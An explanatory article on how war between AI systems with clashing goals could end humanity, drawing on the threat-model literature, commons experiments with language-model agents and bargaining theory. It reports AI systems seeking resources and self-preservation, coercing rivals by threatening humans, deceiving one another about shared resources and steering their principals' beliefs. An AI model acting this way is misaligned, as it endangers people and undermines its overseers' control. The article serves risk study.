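# War between AI systems with contradictory goals as a route to human extinction

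## The scenario and where it comes from

War between AI systems is one way advanced artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. In this scenario, rival powers hand much of their government or armed forces over to AI systems with incompatible goals. The systems go to war over resources or control, and the fighting or its effects on the planet kill every human, even if no person or AI system intended that.

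Suppose a northern and a southern state both claim the strait between them. Each has an AI system that allocates the budget, runs the arms factories and commands the air defences and cyber forces. Ministers review the systems' decisions, but there are thousands a day and they are usually good, so ministers approve nearly all of them. Each government has told its system to secure the strait permanently, and each system faithfully serves its principal (the person, state or organisation it acts for). While talks drag on, the northern system moves missile batteries forward to cover a convoy. The southern system classifies the move as preparation for an attack and knocks out the radars behind the batteries. By evening the two systems are striking each other's bases, power stations and satellites faster than ministers can follow. How many people survive depends on which weapons the systems can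 access and how much of the food and power supply they were running.

*The Future of AI Is War*, an article in The Nation, presents a popular version that uses real military programmes. In its scenario, JADC2, a Pentagon project to connect sensors, targeting software and weapons, commands the American forces. The National Defense Control Center, which Russia opened in Moscow in 2014, commands the Russian forces, and Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, a Chinese concept, commands China's. All three make errors, nuclear weapons are within their reach, and human extinction follows as "collateral damage". The article is more a warning than an analysis. It describes JADC2 as a way to help commanders decide and the Moscow centre as a source of guidance for senior officers, so the reader has to imagine how they go from advising to commanding. The catastrophe also results mostly from machine error, and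 the systems' goals conflict only because the states' goals do.

### The chain of conditions

The scenario requires five conditions to be met. AI systems on opposing sides must have contradictory goals. The systems, or the powers behind them, must fail to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. The systems must hold real power through delegation, which means giving an AI system the authority or practical ability to decide or act where a human did before. An incident must grow into general war before people can stop it. The war must kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in it.

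The probability of the whole is the product of five probabilities, provided that each is the probability of its condition *given that the earlier ones hold*:

P(extinction by this route) = P(goals clash) × P(no deal, given that) × P(enough power, given both) × P(general war, given all three) × P(everyone dies, given all four)

Nobody has measured any of these. The figures below are made up, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

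| Condition | Overall | In a racing world | In a calm world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory goals | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Bargaining fails | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Enough delegated power | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| An incident becomes general war | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| The war kills everyone | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Product | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.00015% |

Multiplying the values in the "overall" column gives 0.1%. No single step in the scenario is absurd, which is why telling a story of this kind step by step makes it seem more probable than it is.

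But that column treats the links as independent, and they almost certainly are not. Suppose the future is equally likely to be a racing world, in which hostile powers rush AI into service, or a calm one. Every "overall" figure is the average of the two figures beside it, so no link has become more likely on average. But the probability of extinction is now the average of the two worlds' products, about 0.7%, which is seven times the first answer. It is higher because the failures tend to occur together. A race makes bargaining harder, puts weapons under machine control and leaves less time to stop an incident.

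Dependence can also lower the estimate. Perhaps governments will hand real power only to very capable systems, which will also be better at finding deals. Suppose the chance of enough delegated power is 90% with capable systems and 10% with crude ones, and the chance of failed bargaining is 5% with capable systems and 35% with crude ones. If the two cases are equally likely, enough delegated power and failed bargaining occur together 4% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent, and the probability of the whole chain drops from 0.1% to 0.04%. So two people could agree on every row of the "overall" column and still differ more than tenfold about the risk. The table also treats delegated power as present or absent, but in practice it comes in degrees, and the degree affects the last two rows as well.

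### How the idea developed

Much of the early work on extinction from AI considered only a single machine. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger catalogued several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. They called war between superintelligent AIs under-explored and gave two reasons for the neglect. Most people in AI safety expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it has no rivals left to fight. Others expected several AIs, but thought these would negotiate so well that they would merge into one.

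Turchin and Denkenberger doubted the hard-takeoff scenario based on a rough calculation. If about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, and their successes are spread evenly over two years, those successes would typically be about seven days apart. A self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself, so a week may be too short for the leader to pull away. The estimate depends on the assumed spacing, and it would not apply to a leader with a long head start. If it is even roughly right, though, the result would be a multipolar world, with several AI systems or AI-equipped powers of comparable strength and none able to dominate. A small-scale example would be three navies of similar size, each under its own AI command system.

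Turchin and Denkenberger discuss the war itself only briefly. They call it "clear" that human extinction is possible if two or more AIs fight on Earth, but give no probability. The fight might be a cyber war, an economic war of attrition or a hot war, and might change form whenever a side saw a benefit. They consider a hot war the most dangerous for humans because its indirect effects could cover the planet. Their support for the extinction claim is almost entirely an analogy with a war between superpowers, whose fallout and nuclear winter would reach countries that took no part.

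They also don't think that friendliness to humans would prevent such a war. Two AIs that both aim at human good may hold incompatible ideas of what the good is, as the Christian states of the Reformation did. An AI that cares only about humans could look evil to one that cares about every living thing, even though people would probably be fine under either. An AI that is indifferent to human life could also coerce one that values it by threatening to kill everyone, for instance with a virus. They suggest that if AI develops slowly, it could merge with existing states, either because the military builds it or because government automates one office at a time. The resulting AI-states might inherit today's borders and values. This version of the scenario is the closest to the two states and their strait.

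Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, added a reason to expect many AI systems however fast the takeoff. Once one powerful system works, its makers have an incentive to sell copies, other groups have an incentive to reproduce it, and outsiders will want a share of the control, so a project that starts with one principal and one AI soon has many of both.

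Critch and Krueger are concerned with AI technology whose effects on the world humans could neither stop nor survive, and they observe that two AI systems at war can together amount to such a technology. Neither system has to be lethal to humanity alone, so a developer who examines only one of them could miss the danger. They sort the cases by what the developers knew. Teams at war with each other may build warring systems without coordinating. One team may see that joining the war would make it unsurvivable for humanity, and join anyway. Or the war, or its intensity, may take the developers by surprise. Critch and Krueger use these scenarios to motivate research on detecting violent relationships between AI systems, perhaps with other AI systems to keep the peace, and they state that the scenarios are not predictions.

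*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. War between AI systems falls under conflict. Miscoordination happens among systems that share a goal. In one of the paper's experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling right and the other an Indian convention of pulling left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

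Conflict arises among AI systems with different goals, and war is its violent form. "Conflict" here has a broader meaning than in everyday use. It covers any outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached, including ruinous lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake until no fish are left. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

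The definition also uses the terms "constant-sum" and "mixed-motive". A contest is constant-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, as when two players divide a pot of 100 coins. If the pot shrinks while they argue, the game is mixed-motive, because both can gain by settling early and both can lose by holding out. If they argue until 60 coins are gone and then take 20 each, when they could have had 50 each at the start, the result is a conflict. A constant-sum contest cannot produce a conflict, because no outcome in it is worse for both players than another.

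A contest between parties with contradictory goals is usually mixed-motive rather than constant-sum. Two states that claim the same strait can't both own it, but both can lose ships, ports and cities fighting over it, so they have something to bargain about. What counts as a loss, though, depends on whose preferences are counted. If each system has intent alignment, meaning that it is trying to do what its principal wants, then a war that causes human extinction is about the worst conflict there could be, because both principals die in it. If neither system's objective gives any weight to human life, the two systems might lose rather little in the same war, and humanity would be a bystander that neither had a reason to spare.

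Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning AI agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. They deliberately limit themselves to cases smaller in scale than extinction, so their work is relevant to the early steps of this scenario but hardly at all to extinction itself.

### Scenarios that resemble it

The best-known story of extinction by AI involves a single system. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, gives the usual steps: AI becomes vastly more capable while pursuing goals at odds with human welfare, it acquires resources and protects itself along the way, most possible goals have no place for humans, and so it displaces them. The study counts 14 chains of reasoning of this type from 12 speakers. Aligning the one system would prevent this outcome, but a war between AI systems can break out even when every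 system is doing exactly what its principal asked.

Some argue that having many AIs would be safer than having one. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a single ruling AI could exterminate humanity at whim, but if there were several AIs, an attempt by one would probably fail because their effects may cancel out and some may see an advantage in keeping humans alive. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate extermination, but it is much weaker for a war that kills people as a by-product, because the conflict between the systems would then be the source of the danger and could not be relied on to protect people.

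War between AI systems is harder to distinguish from a war that humans fight with AI tools. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI: a rival may overtake the leader, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. In the paper's account of war, states still do the fighting, but AI shortens the time for decisions, makes the balance of power difficult to judge, and increases the fear that it is shifting. War between AI systems falls under both the second and third dangers because it is a war that nobody can call off. In a war fought with AI tools, people can still decide to stop. The distinction blurs when, for example, an officer is formally in command but has only ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets.

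In the remaining scenario, AI systems fight humanity itself, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, and killing people is the aim or at least the method. Either this kind of war or a war between AIs can lead to the other. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the owners of an escaped AI would probably still have its source code and could release a copy to hunt it down, which would turn a conflict between an AI and its makers into one between two equally strong AIs. They also note that an AI that treats rival AIs as a threat could have a motive to kill all humans, because humans build those rivals.

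## How AI systems come to have contradictory goals

Two AI systems have contradictory goals when no outcome would fully satisfy both goals. In the simplest case, each system works faithfully for a principal, and the principals disagree, as the northern and southern governments do over the strait.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* extends this case to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that existing procedures for settling disagreements between people are slow, while AGIs serving those people would act fast, so disputes could escalate before anyone resolved them. It also argues that no AI could mediate, because it would lack the consent of everyone affected. This claim seems too strong, since governments sometimes let foreign judges draw their borders, and two governments could agree in advance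 to accept an AI's ruling.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if alignment works and nobody stops others from building AGI, more and more people will own an obedient system that can improve itself. Trying to stop others from building AGI could also escalate to nuclear war.

Training can also give a system goals that its developers didn't intend. It rewards what a system does, and a system can do the rewarded thing for many reasons. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care about status and music and who invented contraception. A southern system trained to keep shipping lanes open might come to value control of the lanes for its own sake. Its goal would then conflict with the northern system's, and perhaps with that of its own government, which might be willing to give up the lanes in a good enough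 deal.

Drift toward spite, a preference for harming a rival, would be especially dangerous. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni imagine overseers who train several AI systems side by side and keep whichever earns the highest reward. A system can win by doing well or by making the others do badly, so this selection may produce spite. The danger comes from the structure of the contest, so people can foresee it without predicting the system's exact goal. This is a hypothesis about future training, and the spite would matter most if it carried over to opponents the system had never met. Overseers could simply avoid rewarding the systems competitively, but armies that train AI commanders by having them fight each other in simulations would be deliberately rewarding relative success.

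Well-meaning AI systems can also clash, a possibility Turchin and Denkenberger compare to the Reformation. Their paper *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* considers what happens when two AIs friendly to humans appear at once. One can switch itself off if their goals are identical, or the two can merge if their goals differ only in detail. Both solutions require each AI to believe the other's account of its goals. They could show each other their source code, but it can be faked, and an AI that remains suspicious has a reason to arm. The AIs' concern for people would not necessarily protect people, because each AI could threaten to torture humans unless the other shut down.

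The likelihood of such a war depends on how much worse each system thinks the other's version of the good would be. Suppose each thinks that a world run by its rival would be worth 90% of a world it ran itself, and that each would have an equal chance of winning a war that destroyed a tenth of everything. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.855, while surrendering immediately is worth 0.9. So benevolent systems that understood each other would rather surrender than fight, and would presumably find an even better compromise. They would fight if they considered the rival's ideal close to worthless, as many people in the Reformation did when they believed that the other church led to damnation, or if they didn't believe that the rival was benevolent at all.

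### Why different goals lead to the same resources

AI systems can come into conflict even when their goals don't directly contradict each other. Suppose the northern system's task is to lengthen its citizens' lives and the southern system's is to increase exports. Both could succeed in the same world, but both systems need electricity, chips, minerals and ports, and electricity used by northern laboratories can't also run southern factories.

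Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would try to acquire resources and preserve itself whatever its main goal was. Nick Bostrom later listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. Several of these bring rival systems into direct conflict. A system with the goal of self-preservation has reason to treat any other system that could destroy it as a danger, even one that has made no threat.

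Convergence does not make fighting inevitable. Using a 2016 model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that rational agents would trade and cooperate for as long as this brought them more than taking resources by force. The risk of fighting also depends on how much each system's goal requires. A goal with no limit in space or time can always use more energy, while supplying one city with water takes a limited amount. Scarcity can also be eased for some resources, such as power stations and chip factories, because rivals can build more of them, but the number of straits is fixed.

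*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also links the danger to how far ahead a system plans. It concludes that an AGI with enough capability and a long enough time horizon will confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutional safeguards are in place. The paper leaves cases with several AGIs for later work, so it supports instrumental convergence more than the claim that AI systems would fight each other.

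### The argument that AI would arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger think that militarisation is a convergent goal for AI systems. By militarisation they mean creating the means to kill an opponent, or to change its will without negotiation, and adopting the strategic postures needed to win. Their argument starts with a system that aims to exist for a long time, or whose goal covers the whole Earth. Anyone who could switch it off or compete with it is then an obstacle, including its owners, nation states, other teams building AI and any AIs those teams have finished. Even a system with no rivals has to consider that one may appear later. The system's final goal makes little difference at this stage, because a system that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to make humans happy both need to win first. The second may accept some deaths now to achieve an enormous good later.

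Selection has the same effect. A system with modest aims that declines to compete will lose to systems that do compete. To stay in the contest, it has to adopt military goals for a while, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime.

Turchin and Denkenberger also expect military projects to have an advantage in the race. An AI that rebels early must hide from its makers while it rebuilds itself, but one that cooperates with its owners has their help until late in the process. Armed forces are likely to be the owners most interested in using AI to dominate the outside world. They quote a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem in which a character foresees two strategic computers growing on opposite sides of an ocean, each of which first demands to be made bigger.

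A superintelligent AI might foresee that arming would distort its values, and decide not to arm. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that foresight is enough only for an AI that has no rivals. When there are several AIs, the arms race results from their interaction, and people predicted the nuclear arms race in the 1940s but could not stop it. Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, objected that an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because that would make it too visible. He thought it would more probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make a small weapon, perhaps a biological one. Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of militarisation is broad enough to include these methods.

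Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that an AI would arm itself rests on plausible incentives and historical analogies, without a formal model or experiment. It fits a self-improving AI with a limitless goal much better than a system that a defence ministry has told to hold one strait, though the argument is hardly needed for the second system because the ministry has already armed it. Armed AIs also might not fight. Turchin and Denkenberger think that two of them could settle into a cold war, which they call "semi-stable" because each side would still hope to win and accidents could start a war.

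### When splitting beats fighting

Whether rivals fight over a resource depends partly on how the value they place on a share changes with its size. Suppose two equally strong systems want the same resource, whose total amount is 1. They can split it equally, fight a war that destroys a tenth of it and leaves the winner with 0.9 and the loser with nothing, or hold a binding lottery in which a coin toss gives one of them the whole resource. The table gives the average value of each option to each side.

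| Value of a share | Equal split | War | Binding lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to the share | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Square of the share | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the first units of the resource matter most, as with food for a population, and splitting is much better than fighting. In the last row, half the resource is worth only a quarter of the whole, so both sides prefer even a destructive war to an equal split. The northern system's order to secure the strait permanently may create this preference, because half a strait is of little use if the power on the other shore can close it. An order to keep northern ships moving would not, because a shared strait would satisfy it. Two governments with much the same aim could therefore face very different risks of war because of how they worded their instructions.

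War can be worth more than an even split even if value rises only slightly faster than in proportion to the share. If a share *x* is worth *x*^*k*, the split is worth 0.5^*k*, and a war that destroys 10% of the resource and that each side has an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.9^*k*. War is worth more when 1.8^*k* is greater than 2, which requires *k* to be above about 1.18. When *k* is 2, war is worth more only if it destroys less than about 29% of the resource. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that by human standards, but the system's choice depends on how much of what it values would be destroyed.

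The lottery is better than war in every row, and would be however little the war destroyed. So even rivals with all-or-nothing goals have something to bargain about. But the lottery would be hard to make binding, because the loser would have to hand over everything while its forces were still intact.

Spite changes this result. If each side values its own share minus its rival's, then the split, the war and the lottery are all worth zero to it on average. The contest is then constant-sum, so the destruction leaves neither side worse off by its own measure. With milder spite, war still leaves them worse off, but by less. Fully spiteful systems therefore lack the reason greedy ones have to avoid a wasteful war, which is why the way overseers select systems in training could matter so much.

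### Whether alignment would prevent the war

Intent alignment would remove goals that had drifted from what an AI system's principals intended, including spite, but it would not reconcile rival governments. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether aligned systems could fight wars that their principals would have rejected on reflection. They leave aside wars that leaders knowingly choose.

Some researchers think AI systems could fight a war that their principals, the people or governments they act for, don't want. Two things would have to go wrong together. A system would have to lack some ability it needs to avoid conflict, or misunderstand its principal's wishes about conflict and cooperation, and consulting the principal would have to fail to catch the mistake. A government in a hurry might commit itself early to a design that can't make believable promises or safely reveal private information,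 and be unable to replace it later. A system might also underestimate how bad its principal thinks a war would be. Normally it would ask before doing anything irreversible, but an earlier catastrophe might have left nobody able to answer or overrule it. Or the system might have unintentionally corrupted its principal's preferences. For example, if months of its briefings had persuaded a government's ministers that any concession would invite an attack, asking them would only confirm the error.

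One reply is that leaders would tell their systems to stop, because a capable and truthful adviser would have warned them well in advance that a war with the other power would probably kill them and everyone they knew. The great powers have avoided nuclear war with each other so far, and they are few enough to negotiate. On this view, making each system reliably serve its own principal removes most of the danger, and the systems can resolve what remains.

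War could start even if no leader is reckless and no AI system is disloyal. In one hypothetical scenario, leaders see that their AI is excellent at logistics and intelligence analysis, and assume that it is equally good at managing a crisis. It recommends a standing threat to retaliate immediately if the other side crosses a certain line. This is the safest policy by its own analysis, and the leaders agree. The other side's system has made a similar threat. When an incident triggers both, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they leave the AI in charge because they think it can run the war better than they can.

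This scenario is weak because it requires governments to give near-total control of their most dangerous weapons to systems that are bad at predicting the worst possible outcome. An AI good enough to earn that trust should be able to forecast that its own threats might end in disaster. This seems a strong objection if the systems are capable at all kinds of tasks. It is less convincing for a period in which AI is better than people at most military tasks but nobody has seen it handle a real crisis against another AI. Leaders could easily misjudge it then, and competition would give them a reason to hand over control before they knew how it would behave.

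Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept that aligned AI assistants could eventually do much of the research on preventing conflict, and faster than people could. They therefore want researchers to focus now on problems that can't wait, such as how to stop the first aligned systems from locking in bad commitments.

### Experiments with shared resources

The fishery experiment that Hammond and colleagues cited tests, on a small scale, what happens when several AI systems seek the same resource. It comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and uses a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5.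 If the lake starts full, each of the five agents can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, in this lake and in the equivalent pasture and pollution games, emptied the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 7% for GPT-4. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and a prompt asking them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did also helped. The failures therefore seem to have come largely from not thinking through the consequences, which better models might fix. Piatti and colleagues also tested contradictory goals more directly, by adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four established GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33%, though in some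 runs the others talked the newcomer into restraint.

Later work has superseded these results. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with four agents and a pool worth $120. When the agents had equal power, most models sustained the pool. Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit as they do. A "king" chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a further version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table gives the share of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

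| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah's game is more forgiving than GovSim, so the high scores among equals do not show that models have become much more cooperative since 2024. In GovSim an agent gets nothing for the fish it leaves in the lake, while in Borah's game every agent also receives an equal payment from whatever stays in the pool. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point and leaving it earns every agent 0.75, so the temptation to take is small. The comparison across a row is more informative, because the model stays the same and only the distribution of power changes. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run with four equals and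 in none with a king.

That bears only loosely on the hope that several AI systems of comparable strength would restrain one another. The weaker agents in Borah's game had no way to punish the king, whereas a state facing a stronger neighbour can arm, find allies or threaten retaliation. All four agents also ran on the same model, so the game had no rival principals with their own instructions. None of these experiments involves violence. They test whether agents ruin something they all need, which is a conflict in the broad sense. Most of the models tested are also well behind the strongest of late 2026.

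Greater ability alone may not solve the problem. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 under a king. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share an energy supply, cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by doing so.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes the latest successor to GovSim, in which five agents share a fishery, propose laws written as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake can't support all five through fishing alone, so their goals are incompatible. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members,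 but then rejected those laws.

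## Why rivals that could bargain may still go to war

States often reject arrangements that would leave everyone better off, like the agents that voted down laws that would have saved them. Wars kill soldiers and destroy ships and cities, and most end in some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. If the sides had agreed on that division beforehand, each could have kept what it lost in the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from reaching such agreements.

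Some wars happen because leaders misjudge the likely losses, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon thought these causes were important, but asked whether leaders who reason well and take every loss into account could still end up fighting. His theory is therefore well suited to AI systems, which may reason better than the human leaders they replace. But if their objectives give no weight to human life, AI systems could still go to war because the losses fall on others.

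### The bargaining range

Suppose the strait is worth 1 to each of the two powers, and they can divide it in any proportion, for instance by sharing the tolls. The North would win a war with probability 0.6. The winner would take the whole strait, and the war would do each side damage worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the North and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the South. The North prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and the South prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for the North. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the North between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

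This set of divisions is the bargaining range. If *p* is the North's chance of winning, and *c*(N) and *c*(S) are the costs of war to the North and the South, the North's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*(N) and *p* + *c*(S). The width of the range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The range exists even when the North is much stronger. With a 0.9 chance of winning, the North would accept no less than 0.8 of the strait, and the South would concede up to all of it.

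The result depends on three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side can prefer a gamble on the whole prize to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Third, the prize must be divisible. Fearon thought these assumptions were mild for states, but the second is less safe for AI systems, since those with all-or-nothing goals may prefer the gamble.

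Fearon used the bargaining range to reject several familiar explanations of war. The lack of a world government, for example, explains why states can fight, but not why they would fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. He kept two explanations, private information and the commitment problem. Private information means facts about strength or resolve that one side knows and the other cannot check. In a commitment problem, one side cannot make its promise believable, so a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails.

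### What each side hides

Suppose the North now puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the South puts the North's chance at 0.4. The North therefore demands at least 0.6, and the South offers at most 0.5. No deal satisfies both, although the war would be as destructive as before and at least one of them has the odds wrong.

Two rational sides with the same facts should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so if their estimates differ, each must know something that the other doesn't. But each also knows that the other has secrets, so it should trust its own estimate less. If they shared what they knew, they would find the bargaining range again. Fearon argues that they don't because each side gains by exaggerating its strength to get better terms, and sometimes by hiding it to make an attack a surprise.

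Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan for winning, the plan might no longer have worked.

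A southern AI system that had found a way into the North's air defence network would have the same difficulty. If it proved this, the North would close the gap, but if it kept quiet, the North would go on bargaining as though its defences worked. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. They also point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two sides could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

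Counting a rival's chips would help only a little in judging its strength. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage writes that even exact knowledge of where the computing hardware is would leave large gaps. A country may run a data centre in another country, the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes, and a better algorithm gets more out of each chip.

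War can also happen when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose both know that the North would win with probability 0.6 and that war would do 0.1 of damage to the North, but only the South knows how much damage it would suffer itself. The North thinks the South's damage is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. If the North demands 0.65, the South will accept in either case. If the North demands 0.85, the South will accept only if its damage would be 0.25. Otherwise it will fight, which leaves the North with an average of 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.675, on average. This is slightly more than 0.65, so a rational North makes the larger demand, which has a 50% chance of starting a war.

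The North can't solve this by asking, because a South that expected heavy losses from war would claim to expect light ones. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal is believable only if a bluffer would be reluctant to send it, as with mobilising troops, and such signals are often believable because they make war more likely.

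Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that researchers had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet many of these wars continue for much longer. Better information can even make war more likely, as it did for Britain in the 1930s. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for years and made larger and larger concessions, but as it learned more, it became convinced that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. AI that improves intelligence could therefore prevent wars caused by mistaken beliefs about the other side, but it might not prevent those in which each side understands the other perfectly.

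### Deals that would not last

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

A large advantage from striking first puts states in this position. Suppose the North's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if the South does, and that each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A deal must give the North at least 0.65 to remove its reason to attack, but at most 0.6 to remove the South's, so no deal can do both. Fearon doubted that this had often been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was extremely valuable, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thought a first-strike advantage usually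 made other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. Cyber weapons could create the same kind of advantage, because a method of attack is useless once the target finds and fixes the vulnerability it exploits.

Shifting power creates a commitment problem that lasts longer. Suppose the strait is now worth 1 in every period, say a year, and each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Holding the strait forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war does 0.5 of damage to each side, once, and the winner keeps the strait forever. The North would win a war today with probability 0.7, so war now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 to it.

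But the South is about to deploy a better AI system, after which the North's chance of winning will be only 0.4. War would then be worth 3.5 to the North and 5.5 to the South. Since the South wouldn't accept less than 5.5 out of the 10, the North could hope for at most 4.5 from that point on. Even if the South gave up the whole strait in the first period, peace would be worth no more than 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to the North, so the North does better by attacking now.

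Both sides would be better off if the South left the North 0.7 of the strait forever. The North would get 7 instead of 6.5, and the South would get 3 instead of the 2.5 it can expect from war today. But both know that the South will be able to demand more once it is stronger. The table compares this case with two slower declines.

| North's chance of winning | War now | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in one period | 6.5 | 4.15 to 5.05 |
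| Falls from 0.7 to 0.6 in one period | 6.5 | 5.95 to 6.85 |
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over ten periods | 6.5 | 6.5 or more |

The lower figure in the first two rows is what the North gets if the South always drives the hardest possible bargain later, as the rising side does in Fearon's model. In the second row, peace is possible but depends on the South's restraint. The North has to expect about 0.61 of the strait in later periods, even though the South could push it down to 0.55. In the third row, the North ends up just as weak as in the first, but its chance of winning falls by only 0.03 each period. The South can make up for each small loss as it happens, by giving the North 0.92 of the strait in the first period and somewhat less in each later one. This keeps the peace even if the South never offers more than it must. The danger of war therefore depends more on how much power shifts before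 the two sides can strike a new bargain than on the total decline.

Rapid AI progress could shift power between rivals faster than they can negotiate. Brundage writes that development decisions already change the competitive balance over weeks and months, while arms control agreements that relied on verification took years to negotiate and carry out. If AI systems begin to improve their own successors, one side could pull ahead before the other had drafted a proposal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing towards superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as a larger danger than private information.

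The resemblance depends on one side improving faster than the other. If both improve at the same pace, their chances of winning may hardly change, even if progress is very fast. Spies could also copy a breakthrough before it made much difference. And a new weapon design still has to be procured and manufactured before it can be used, so a sudden advance in software may shift military power only gradually, although a cyber weapon would skip most of those steps.

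In this model the North attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon didn't think this caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He also noted that a rising power can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals make matching gains in territory. The South might share its new system for the same reason, if the North could be sure it was getting the real one.

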